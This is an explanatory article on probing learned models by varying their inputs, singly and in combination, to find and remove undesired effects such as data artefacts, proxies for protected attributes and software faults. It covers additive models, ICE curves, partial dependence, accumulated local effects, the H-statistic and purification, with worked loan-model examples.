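# Probing combinations of inputs in a learned model to find and remove undesired effects

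## What does it mean to probe combinations of inputs, and when is an effect undesired?

Probing a learned model means changing its inputs and recording how its output changes. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of death, and banks use them to decide on loans. A model can be accurate and still respond to something that should not affect its output, such as a borrower's race or a side effect of earlier medical treatment. Probing is one way to find such a response, and in some models the person who finds it can then remove it. Most people begin by changing a single input, which can miss effects that appear only when two or more inputs change together.

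### Main effects, interactions and the additive model

A learned model is a function that takes a list of input variables, or features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, such as age and income, and returns an output $F(x)$, such as a probability. An algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs roughly match the outcomes in a set of training examples, so nobody writes it by hand. The developers then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples that they kept out of the training.

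A main effect is the part of the model's output $F$ that depends on one input variable alone. An interaction is the part that depends on two or more input variables jointly and is not a sum of their separate effects. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) gives the standard definition, in which $x_j$ and $x_k$ interact if the effect of changing $x_j$ on $F$ depends on the value of $x_k$. For numerical inputs, this means that the mixed derivative $\partial^2 F / \partial x_j \partial x_k$ is nonzero for at least some of the data. For yes/no inputs, a difference between two differences replaces the derivative. If two inputs do not interact, $F$ is the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on $x_j$ and one that does not depend on $x_k$.

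Whether the effects of inputs add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Many classifiers add contributions as log-odds, $s = \log(p/(1-p))$, then convert the total to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a paper on predicting hospital outcomes, gives a table that converts log-odds of 0 to a probability of 0.50, +2 to 0.88 and −1 to 0.27. One extra point of log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability varies. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 adds about one. Two inputs that each add one point of log-odds therefore have no interaction on the log-odds scale but a small one on the probability scale.

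The additive model with pair terms makes these parts visible. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability of "yes". The function $g$ converts it to log-odds, and $b_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a shape function of one input, which can be plotted as a curve, and each $f_{jk}$ is a shape function of two inputs, which can be plotted as a heat map. The version without pairs is called a GAM (generalized additive model), and the version with pairs is called a GA2M. A widely used variety is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the software library of that name, describes an algorithm that cycles through the functions and improves one at a time, in steps so small that the order of the inputs does not matter. The algorithm can also select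 pair terms automatically.

Such a model can be nearly as accurate as models that are too complex to read. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained one to predict where the ground spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The EBM, which consisted of a constant, five curves and ten heat maps, reached 0.88. A random forest reached 0.89 and boosted trees reached 0.92, but both methods combine too many decision trees for anyone to read as a whole.

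### A loan model with four cells

An invented example shows why combinations matter. Suppose a bank's model takes two yes/no inputs: whether the applicant moved house in the past year and whether they are self-employed. The table gives the log-odds of approval, with the probability in brackets.

| | Not self-employed | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Did not move | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) |
| Moved | 2 (0.88) | −1 (0.27) |

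An analyst starts from an applicant with "no" on both inputs. Changing either answer alone to "yes" leaves the output at 2, a 0.88 probability of approval, but changing both lowers the probability to 0.27. Probing one input at a time from this applicant would therefore suggest that neither input matters. If she had started from a self-employed applicant, changing the first answer alone would have revealed the drop, so what one-at-a-time probing finds depends on where it starts.

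The interaction contrast measures the joint effect:

$$F(\text{yes},\text{yes}) - F(\text{yes},\text{no}) - F(\text{no},\text{yes}) + F(\text{no},\text{no}) = -1 - 2 - 2 + 2 = -3$$

This is the difference of differences defined above. Moving house changes the log-odds of approval by −3 for the self-employed and by 0 for everyone else, so the contrast is −3. The odds of approval in the last cell are therefore about one twentieth of what the two separate effects would give.

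In the additive form, this model can be written with $b_0 = 2$, both main effects zero, and a pair term that equals −3 when both answers are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Other divisions produce the same four outputs, since a constant added to one function and subtracted from another cancels out. Hsiao and colleagues explain that programs that fit EBMs therefore shift every function to average zero over the training data and add the constants they remove to $b_0$.

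U.S. bank supervisors recommended this kind of test long ago. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of their guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), advised banks to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's output, and to vary several inputs at once because this "can provide evidence of unexpected interactions". The agencies have since revised the guidance.

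### Four kinds of undesired effect

Most interactions are no cause for alarm. In a model of death from pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues found that predicted risk rises with age among patients without cancer and is highest for the youngest among patients with it. They put this down to the difference between childhood and adult cancers and did not suggest any repair. An effect is undesired when the dependence would cause harm or error in the model's intended use, even if it is accurate on the training data. Such effects have at least four distinct origins:

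- A pattern can be true of the data but harmful in use, as when a model assigns a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more intensively.
- An artefact can come from the way people recorded the data, as when a hospital data set holds normal heart rates as zeros.
- A model can rely on a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic such as race on which the decision should not depend, or on a proxy for it, as when a lender's model uses a postcode that largely indicates an applicant's race.
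- A software fault can corrupt the inputs, as when a program swaps a patient's first and last measurements before they reach the model.

Whether an effect is undesired depends largely on the model's intended use. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes software from Google Research that lets a user edit the inputs of a single case and rerun the model. Students at MIT applied it to a model they had trained to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk, using a sample from a data set of more than 150,000 recorded stops. Age, gender and race all affected the output, and for many records, changing only the officer's identity reversed the prediction. These effects were findings for the students, who wanted to learn how the police had behaved, but they would be defects in a tool that advised officers whom to search.

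### Why a good test score does not exclude them

Developers usually draw the test set from the same source as the training set, so the two share the same oddities. Asthmatic patients in a test set had also received intensive care, so the low predictions are right for them. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) concludes that a model with high test accuracy would still probably fail for an asthmatic patient who had not yet been treated.

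A joint effect in the Christchurch model has the same origin. Where shaking exceeded 0.51 g (about half the acceleration of gravity) and groundwater lay less than 1.2 metres down, the pair term contributed −0.7 to the log-odds, which roughly halves the odds of spreading. Soil mechanics predicts the opposite, because shallow water saturates more of the soil that can liquefy. Hsiao and colleagues traced the effect to 35 sites in that region, only two of which had spread. They suspect that something absent from the inputs, such as soil type, protected the rest. Those 35 sites are under 1% of the roughly 5,100 training sites, so overall accuracy would barely change even if every similar prediction were wrong.

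Testing can miss errors caused by recording artefacts. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, describe a pneumonia data set in which 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate and were given a zero instead. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, the range that covers normal rates. Across that gap, the model added a constant 0.22 to the log-odds of death, whereas a zero lowered them by 0.04. No test patient fell in the gap, so testing could not reveal the error. If a hospital later connected a monitor that supplied true heart rates, the model would put the odds of death for a patient with a normal pulse about 30% higher than under the old coding. Chen and colleagues add that the model might stay accurate indefinitely if every future normal rate were also recorded as a zero.

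With protected attributes, a model can score higher because of the defect. If past decisions depended on race, so do the outcomes in the test set, and a model that uses race will match them better than one that does not. Deleting the race column may not remove the effect, because other inputs can act as proxies for race. Harmless proxies are common. For example, Hsiao and colleagues suggest that elevation affects their model's output partly because low ground tends to be near a river.

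Wexler and colleagues report two software faults that had gone unnoticed. In one, a researcher saw that a production model's output did not change with an input they expected to be important, and found a bug that kept this input from reaching the model in live use. In the other, the code that prepared a health model's data had swapped the first and last measurements. The same code had prepared the training, validation and test sets, so the error figures looked reasonable even though the model was, in the engineer's words, "just solving a different problem."

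When two inputs are highly correlated, a curved effect of one input may fit the data about as well as an interaction between the two. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* warns that, as a result, even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the process it predicts. A model with the curved effect and a model with the interaction give nearly the same outputs where the data lie, so we cannot use test accuracy to choose between them, but their outputs may differ greatly for an unusual combination of inputs.

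### The procedure and the outside judgement

The work of finding and removing an undesired effect follows a short cycle:

1. Vary the inputs, singly and together, and record the output. In an additive model, plotting the shape functions does much of this at once.
2. Look for effects that are large, that run in a surprising direction, or that appear where there are few data.
3. Judge each of them against knowledge of the domain and of how people collected the data.
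4. Edit the model, or repair the data or the software if the fault lies there.
5. Check again, by probing the changed model and by measuring its accuracy.

In the loan model, the edit could be as simple as setting the pair term to zero, which brings the last cell back to 2. Some loss of accuracy is expected in the final check, because the test data contain the pattern that the edit removes. When Hsiao and colleagues replaced the shape functions that contradicted soil mechanics, the model lost 4–5% in accuracy, but that loss does not show whether the edit was right or wrong.

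The cycle depends on someone judging whether an effect is undesired, because the model cannot. The pair term for age and cancer and the pair term for shaking and groundwater are both grids of numbers that improved the fit, but medical knowledge makes the first plausible and physics makes the second suspect. Caruana and colleagues state that their model, though easy to read, rests on correlation, and that its curves could change if it were retrained with an input added or removed. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly argues that an accurate and transparent EBM may still give explanations that an expert could not justify.

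In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the banking agencies recommend this kind of outside judgement, which they call "effective challenge". It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed. The agencies also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

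Outside judgement can also be wrong. Thirty-three of the 35 Christchurch sites did not move, and if soil type was the reason, a model corrected to agree with the general physics will overstate the danger at similar sites. An engineer who makes that edit assumes that the next site will follow the general physics more closely than those 33 did.

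## How can one see what a trained model does when its inputs are varied?

In an additive model, the shape functions show how the output responds to each input. A random forest or a neural network has no such functions, so an analyst has to run it on altered inputs and plot how its outputs change. This requires only a set of records and the ability to run the model, so it works for any type of model, including one whose internal workings are private.

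### Editing a single record

The simplest probe is to change one value in one record and run the model again. If $x$ is the original record and $x'$ is the edited copy, the effect of the edit is $F(x') - F(x)$. Wexler and colleagues give an example with a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. For one person with capital gains of 3,411 dollars, the network's score for "yes" was 0.336. Changing the gains to 20,000 dollars raised the score to 0.991.

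The What-If Tool can also search the data for the most similar person whom the model classifies differently. In this case that person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. A plot over the whole range of gains showed that the network's score was lower for small gains than for either zero or large ones, so higher gains did not always raise it. About 90% of the people in the data had no gains, so the low scores applied to an unusual group.

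As in the loan model, the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the record. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, studied a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, and measured how much each person's smoking status changed the prediction in their own record and how much the same value changed it in other people's records. Among seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, smoking added about 7,200 dollars more to the prediction in their own records than in other people's. For smokers with an index below 30, it added about 8,800 dollars less.

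### One curve per record

An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, extends the edit to a whole range of values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the method. For record $i$ and input $x_j$, the curve is

$$\mathrm{ICE}_{i}(v) = F(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

Here $v$ is the value that the analyst gives to $x_j$, and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the recorded values of all the other inputs. The procedure is as follows:

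1. Choose an input and a list of values that spans its observed range.
2. Take one record and run the model once for each value on the list, without changing the other inputs.
3. Join the outputs into a curve.
4. Do the same for the other records, or for a random sample of them, and draw all the curves in one plot.

If the chosen input does not interact with any other, the model is a sum $g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, and the curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves with different shapes therefore indicate an interaction. Whether inputs interact depends on the output's scale, so it makes sense to plot the curves on the scale where the model adds effects, such as log-odds.

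When the curves start at very different heights, differences in shape are hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues suggest subtracting from each curve its value at a common point, usually the input's lowest or highest observed value, so that all the curves meet there. They also colour the curves by a second input, which can show where an interaction comes from.

They applied both steps to data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. The model predicted symptom scores after 15 weeks for 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment in a patient's record barely changed the prediction on average, but it changed individual predictions by between −3 and +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the observed range of scores. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married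 patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. This does not establish that marriage changes how well a treatment works, because it describes only the fitted model.

### Averaging the curves

Hundreds of curves are hard to read at once, so many analysts plot only their average. This is partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For $N$ records, it is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

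To compute one point on the plot, the analyst sets $x_j$ to $v$ in every record, runs the model on all the altered records and averages the outputs. The version for two inputs sets both of them in every record:

$$\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(v, w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(v,\, w,\, x_{i,-jk})$$

Varying two inputs together produces a surface, which one can draw as a heat map. With 50 values per input, this plot requires 2,500 runs of the model per record, compared with 50 for a plot of one input.

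The one-input average can hide an effect completely. Suppose the model is $F = x_1 x_2$ and $x_2$ is −1 and +1 equally often in the data. The table shows the output as $x_1$ changes.

| Value given to $x_1$ | Records with $x_2 = -1$ | Records with $x_2 = +1$ | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The partial dependence of $x_1$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(v) = 0$ for every $v$, so the plot is a flat line, which looks as if the model ignored $x_1$. The individual curves show the effect as two lines that cross at zero, one falling and one rising. The two-input plot also shows it. There are no other inputs to average over, so $\mathrm{PD}_{12}(v, w) = vw$, which is +1 in two opposite corners and −1 in the other two. The interaction contrast, calculated as in the loan example, is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4.

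Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in which the outcome rose with $x_2$ when $x_3$ was zero or above and fell with $x_2$ otherwise, and fitted boosted trees to them. The partial dependence plot for $x_2$ was nearly flat, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

A flat average can therefore mean either that the model ignores an input or that opposite effects cancel. The individual curves usually show which, because effects cannot cancel within a single record. But even if every curve is flat, the curves cover only the combinations in the data. In the four-cell loan model, every curve for moving house would be flat if the analyst's records included no self-employed applicants.

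### Prospector and the What-If Tool

Several research groups have built software that lets people probe a model this way without writing code. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes Prospector, which shows a patient's record as a list of sliders. Dragging a slider changes the value and immediately updates the predicted risk. The background colour along each slider shows the risk the model would predict at the other values, and the software greys out values known to be impossible. It can also suggest changes that would lower a high-risk patient's prediction.

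Prospector also draws partial dependence plots, and one of them exposed a problem in the data. In a model of disease risk, the predicted risk should have risen with blood glucose, but the curve dipped sharply near the average glucose level. A histogram under the plot showed that most patients had exactly the average value. The developers had filled in missing test results with the average, so for most patients the recorded value carried no information about their glucose. The zeros used for normal heart rates in the pneumonia data are a similar artefact.

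The What-If Tool sets each input to ten evenly spaced values and plots the model's response, either for one record or averaged over the whole data set. It can show two models on the same plot. On an ordinary laptop, it handles roughly 100,000 records of tabular data.

The previous section mentioned a production model that never received one of its inputs. The researcher who found the fault had loaded 2,000 test records into the What-If Tool, edited values by hand and rerun the model many times before turning to the plots. For one input, the curve was flat for every record they looked at. This suggested that the model was not using the input at all, whereas a flat average alone could also have come from opposite effects cancelling out. A check of the code confirmed that the model was not using the input.

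Each curve in both tools shows the effect of varying one input. To probe a pair of inputs, the user can edit one value in a record and see how the curve for the other input changes. This is practical only if the user already suspects a particular pair.

Researchers still use these kinds of plot, and free R and Python packages can draw them. *Statistical enhanced learning for modeling and prediction tennis matches at Grand Slam* (2025) describes ICE curves as a way to find interactions and outliers. In Oh's 2026 experiments, ICE curves for a model of wine quality showed that changing only the alcohol content moved the predicted probability by 0.29 on average.

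### Combinations that never occur

All of these methods put a new value into a record without changing the rest. If the inputs are correlated, many of the resulting records could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later version with Zhou as third author, 2021) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would make the analyst evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so its output for them depends on how its algorithm extrapolates.

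Suppose, for example, that a data set has ten records in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and take the values 0 to 9. The model's output is $x_1$, plus 10 whenever the two inputs differ by more than 1. The inputs never differ in the data, so the output on real records is $x_1$.

To compute the partial dependence at $x_1 = 5$, the analyst sets $x_1$ to 5 in all ten records and leaves $x_2$ at its original values, 0 to 9. The model outputs 5 for the three records where $x_2$ is 4, 5 or 6, and 15 for the other seven, which do not resemble anything in the data. The average is (3 × 5 + 7 × 15) / 10 = 12, although the model outputs 5 on the only real record with $x_1 = 5$.

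Flexible real models can behave just as oddly away from their training data, though they contain no penalty like this. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points where the outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$. The forests were roughly accurate near the data points. There were almost no data where one input was high and the other low, so each tree's prediction there was an average of points from one end of the data or the other. This made the forests' output in those regions vary with $x_2$, even though it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks' outputs in the same regions varied widely from one training run to the next.

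The same weakness affects importance scores computed by shuffling one input and measuring the loss of accuracy. In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch gave five inputs identical effects and correlated two of them. Shuffling made those two look more important than the other three in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models, which apply the same slope everywhere. The problem therefore arises only when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible, but these conditions often occur together.

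Partial dependence curves can be misleading even when the model fits well. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted neural networks to 50 simulated data sets with two highly correlated inputs. The networks were about as accurate as the noise in the data allowed, yet many of the partial dependence curves were too far from the true effects to be useful.

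ICE plots can at least show where a model is extrapolating if each curve is marked at the record's real value, as Goldstein and colleagues do. For a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 white wines, the curves for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then began to rise. None of the marked points for these wines lay on the rising part, so the model was extrapolating there. Goldstein and colleagues think the rise probably reflects the trend among high-alcohol wines.

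One could also limit each curve to the values that are plausible for its record. Hooker and Mentch point out that this requires estimating which values are plausible, and that averaging the shortened curves could be badly misleading. Different records would contribute to different parts of the average, so an effect of $x_2$ could appear as an effect of $x_1$. They discuss one alternative, which is to fit an additive model to either the data or the complex model's outputs and plot its functions.

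### Adding up small local changes

Apley's own solution, accumulated local effects or ALE, is to make only small changes to each record and add up the results. A journal published the method in 2020 in a paper by Apley and Jingyu Zhu. The procedure for one input is:

1. Divide the input's range into $K$ intervals with boundaries $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, usually so that each interval holds the same number of records.
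2. For every record in an interval, run the model with the input at the upper boundary and again at the lower boundary, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In symbols, with $n_k$ records in interval $k$, $k(v)$ for the interval that contains $v$, and $c$ for the constant:

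$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, z_{k-1} < x_{ij} \le z_k} \big[F(z_k,\, x_{i,-j}) - F(z_{k-1},\, x_{i,-j})\big] - c$$

In the ten-record example, let the interval boundaries be the whole numbers. The record with both inputs at 5 lies in the interval from 4 to 5, and its difference is $F(5,5) - F(4,5) = 5 - 4 = 1$. The penalty of 10 does not apply, because the two inputs never differ by more than 1. Every other step between whole numbers also adds 1, so the curve rises by 5 between 0 and 5, as the output on real records does. In the table, the average output on the real records, 4.5, is added back to the ALE curve so that the methods can be compared.

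| Value of $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the real record | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Partial dependence | 8 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| ALE plus 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Most of the partial dependence curve's error here is a shift of 7 or 8 points, which would not mislead someone who reads only the curve's shape. But the shape is also wrong at the ends, where the curve is flat from 0 to 1 and rises by 2 from 8 to 9.

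For two inputs, ALE divides the plane into a grid of cells. It averages the difference of differences across the four corners of each cell, adds up these averages across cells, and removes the main effects. Apley tested the one-input version on the 50 neural networks described above, and its curves were close to the true effects every time.

ALE also takes much less computing than partial dependence. It needs two runs of the model per record for one input and four for a pair, however fine the grid is. On census data for 30,162 people, Apley's ALE plot of age against weekly working hours took about 15 seconds, while the partial dependence plot took about 35 minutes on a coarser grid. The two plots were nearly identical, so unrealistic combinations do not always distort partial dependence.

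One drawback of this method is that the analyst has to choose the intervals, and wide ones bring the original problem back. If an interval in the ten-record example runs from 3 to 5, it contains the records at 4 and 5. The first gives $F(5,4) - F(3,4) = 2$. The second gives $F(5,5) - F(3,5) = 5 - 13 = -8$, because 3 and 5 are far enough apart to trigger the penalty. The average is −3, so the curve falls by 3 where it should rise by 2. Narrow intervals avoid this but leave fewer records to average in each. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, used 20 intervals for each continuous input, with boundaries at quantiles of the data.

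Pair plots have two further drawbacks. Some cells of the grid may contain no records to average, and an unusual combination that worries the analyst may well fall in one of them. The plots are also easy to misread because they leave out the main effects. In Apley's census model, the pair plot fell by 0.5 in log-odds for 75-year-olds as their working week went from 35 to 80 hours, which looks as if longer hours lowered their chance of a high income. Once the main effect of hours is added, the log-odds rise by about 0.6.

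Opposing effects can also cancel out in ALE. In the model $F = x_1 x_2$, if $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output for half the records and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. The ALE curve for $x_1$ is then as flat as the partial dependence curve. Finding joint effects still requires the individual curves or a two-input plot.

### Two ways to fill in the other values

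Partial dependence uses marginal replacement, which combines a chosen value with the other inputs of every record, whether or not they fit together. Conditional replacement uses only combinations that resemble real cases, for instance by averaging the output over records where the input already has roughly the chosen value. Marginal replacement shows how the output would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same, whereas the conditional average shows what the model typically outputs for cases that have that value.

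The ten-record example shows the difference if we look at $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The conditional average is 5 for records with $x_2 = 5$ and 8 for records with $x_2 = 8$, so its curve rises steadily. But changing $x_2$ from 5 to 4 in a real record leaves the output at 5. The curve rises only because $x_1$ rises along with $x_2$. Apley compares this to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression, where the remaining variables absorb its effect. ALE avoids the problem by comparing two versions of the same record. Anything that stays fixed in the record drops out of the difference, so the ALE curve for $x_2$ is flat.

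The right test depends on the effect one is looking for. Suppose a lender's model receives both race and postcode, but its output depends only on postcode. Changing only race would leave every decision unchanged, which correctly shows that the model does not use race. An engineer who wants to know which input to remove would need this test. Approval rates could still differ widely between racial groups, because postcode acts as a proxy for race, so a regulator concerned about unequal outcomes would need to compare those rates.

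The choice of replacement values can change the results. Oh ranked the inputs of random forests by their importance to individual predictions, once with marginal replacement and once with values from similar records. Agreement between the two rankings was about 0.8 for the insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The largest changes involved strongly correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude. In a simulation with correlated inputs and a known interaction, marginal replacement identified the interacting pair more accurately. Oh keeps marginal replacement as the default and recommends reporting both rankings when inputs are strongly correlated.

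Combinations that are missing from the data may also be worth testing if they could occur once the model is in use. The pneumonia data lacked normal heart rates, so a method that used only realistic records would not have tested one and would have missed the error there.

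## How can one tell that inputs act together, and which combinations deserve a look?

A heat map shows the joint effect of two inputs, but the analyst has to choose the pair first. A model with dozens of inputs has too many pairs to inspect one by one, so the analyst needs a measure of how strongly inputs interact and a way to pick candidates. Both require separating the joint effect from the main effects, and there is more than one way to do that.

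### Splitting the output into parts

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes any model as a sum of terms:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

The sum continues through triples and larger groups, up to one term that contains all $n$ inputs, so it has $2^n$ terms in total. The constant $f_0$ is the average output. Every other term must average zero over each of its own inputs, which keeps main effects out of the pair terms. If the inputs are independent of each other, the terms follow directly from partial dependence:

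$$f_j(v) = \mathrm{PD}_j(v) - f_0, \qquad f_{jk}(v,w) = \mathrm{PD}_{jk}(v,w) - f_j(v) - f_k(w) - f_0$$

If all four kinds of applicant in the four-cell loan model are equally common, the average log-odds of approval is (2 + 2 + 2 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. Applicants who moved house average 0.5, which is 0.75 below the overall average, and those who did not move average 2, which is 0.75 above it. Splitting applicants by self-employment gives the same figures. The pair term is what remains of each cell's log-odds after subtracting the overall average and the separate effects of moving house and self-employment.

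| Applicant | Output | Constant | Moving | Self-employment | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Self-employed only | 2 | 1.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Moved only | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Both | −1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

When the inputs are independent, the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms. Here the two main effects and the pair term each have a variance of 0.5625, so each accounts for a third of the total.

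### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu turned this idea into a score for pairs in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Their H-statistic is the share of a pair's combined effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{PD}_{jk}^2(x_{ij}, x_{ik})}$$

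Before using the formula, the analyst shifts every partial dependence function so that it averages zero over the data. The formula gives 0 if the two inputs' effects add up and 1 if the pair has only a joint effect. Friedman and Popescu also give versions for three inputs together.

In the loan table, the numerator is the sum of the squared pair terms, 4 × 0.75² = 2.25. The shifted outputs are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and −2.25, so the denominator is 3 × 0.75² + 2.25² = 6.75. Therefore $H^2$ is 2.25 / 6.75 = 1/3, and $H$ is about 0.58.

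The result depends on both the model and who is in the data. Suppose only 10% of applicants moved, 10% are self-employed, and the two are independent. The same four outputs then give a squared statistic of 0.82, because few applicants have the combination that produces the main effects. But the typical size of the pair term, measured by its standard deviation, falls from 0.75 to 0.27. So an effect can have a high $H$ even if it is small across the data as a whole.

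A fitted model also picks up some interaction from noise, so an analyst needs to know how large $H$ would be if the inputs did not interact. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes software for rule-based models that uses Friedman and Popescu's solution. The software generates artificial data sets without interactions, fits a model to each and computes $H$ for each model. These values form a reference distribution, which the analyst compares with the $H$ from the real data.

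Oh tested the $H$ statistic on seven invented functions whose interacting pairs were known. It ranked the true pairs first when applied to random forests. With boosted trees, only 54% of the pairs it put at the top were real, and with neural networks only 15%. Scores based on Shapley values, which measure interactions in individual predictions, ranked the true pairs first for all three kinds of model when averaged over many records. One likely reason is that $H$ is a ratio whose denominator is close to zero when neither input matters much, so a little noise can produce a high score. Friedman and Popescu recommend looking for interactions only among inputs that are important to the model overall, which would avoid some of these false alarms.

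*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) measures interactions in neural networks more directly, by averaging the absolute value of the mixed derivative $\partial^2 F / \partial x_j \partial x_k$ over many data points. Many networks consist of straight-line pieces, for which this derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the method temporarily replaces the network's activation functions with smooth ones. In a simulated loan data set with one built-in interaction, the score was high only for the correct pair. The amount of computation per data point grows with the square of the number of inputs, and Najafi and colleagues acknowledge that the full calculation is impossible for some large models.

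### One model, several descriptions

The first section split the same loan model more simply, into a constant of 2 and a pair term of −3 for self-employed applicants who moved. Deleting the pair term gives a different result in each version.

| Applicant | Original | Simple pair term deleted | ANOVA pair term deleted, equal groups | ANOVA pair term deleted, 10% "yes" on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
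| Neither | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) | 2.75 (0.94) | 2.03 (0.88) |
| Self-employed only | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) | 1.25 (0.78) | 1.73 (0.85) |
| Moved only | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) | 1.25 (0.78) | 1.73 (0.85) |
| Both | −1 (0.27) | 2 (0.88) | −0.25 (0.44) | 1.43 (0.81) |

If the bank decides that the joint penalty is unjustified, it wants the outputs in the third column. Deleting the ANOVA term instead would leave self-employed movers with a 44% chance of approval. It would also reduce the chance from 88% to 78% for people who had moved or were self-employed, but not both, although the original model did not penalise them. The penalty would remain as two main effects, which apply to more people.

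The model left after the deletion is closer to the original than any other model without interactions, measured by squared error over the assumed mix of applicants. This helps someone who wants to know how much the interaction contributes, but it is not the repair the bank needs. A safer edit is to add 3 to the pair term in the last cell only, which raises the output there from −1 to 2 and changes no other output, however the program has divided the model. The interaction contrast is −3 under every division, because anything that depends on a single input cancels out.

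### Purification

An editor usually works with whatever split between main effects and interactions the training program produced. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that this split can be misleading even for the simplest interactions. For example, an AND model outputs 1 if both of two yes/no inputs are "yes", and an OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. If the inputs are equally common, the pair terms left after removing the main effects differ only in sign, even though AND and OR look like different kinds of interaction. Both terms are checkerboards of +0.25 and −0.25.

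Their procedure, called purification, converts any additive model with pair terms into the ANOVA form without changing its predictions. For one pair, it works as follows:

1. Take the average of each row of the pair table, weighting each cell by how common it is in the data.
2. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the main effect of the input that defines the rows.
3. Do the same for the columns and the other input's main effect.
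4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

In the loan model, the simple pair table has a row of zeros for people who did not move and a row of 0 and −3 for those who did. With equal weights, the second row averages −1.5. Subtracting this average changes the row to 1.5 and −1.5 and adds −1.5 to the main effect of moving. The columns now average 0.75 and −0.75, and subtracting those averages gives the pair terms of ±0.75 in the first table. The main effect of moving is 0 for "no" and −1.5 for "yes". Its average is −0.75, and moving that into the constant lowers the constant from 2 to 1.25.

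One pass is enough when all cells have equal weight. Lengerich and colleagues prove that, in general, the remaining error falls at least as fast as if it halved at each step. For models with larger groups of inputs, the procedure starts with the largest groups and works down.

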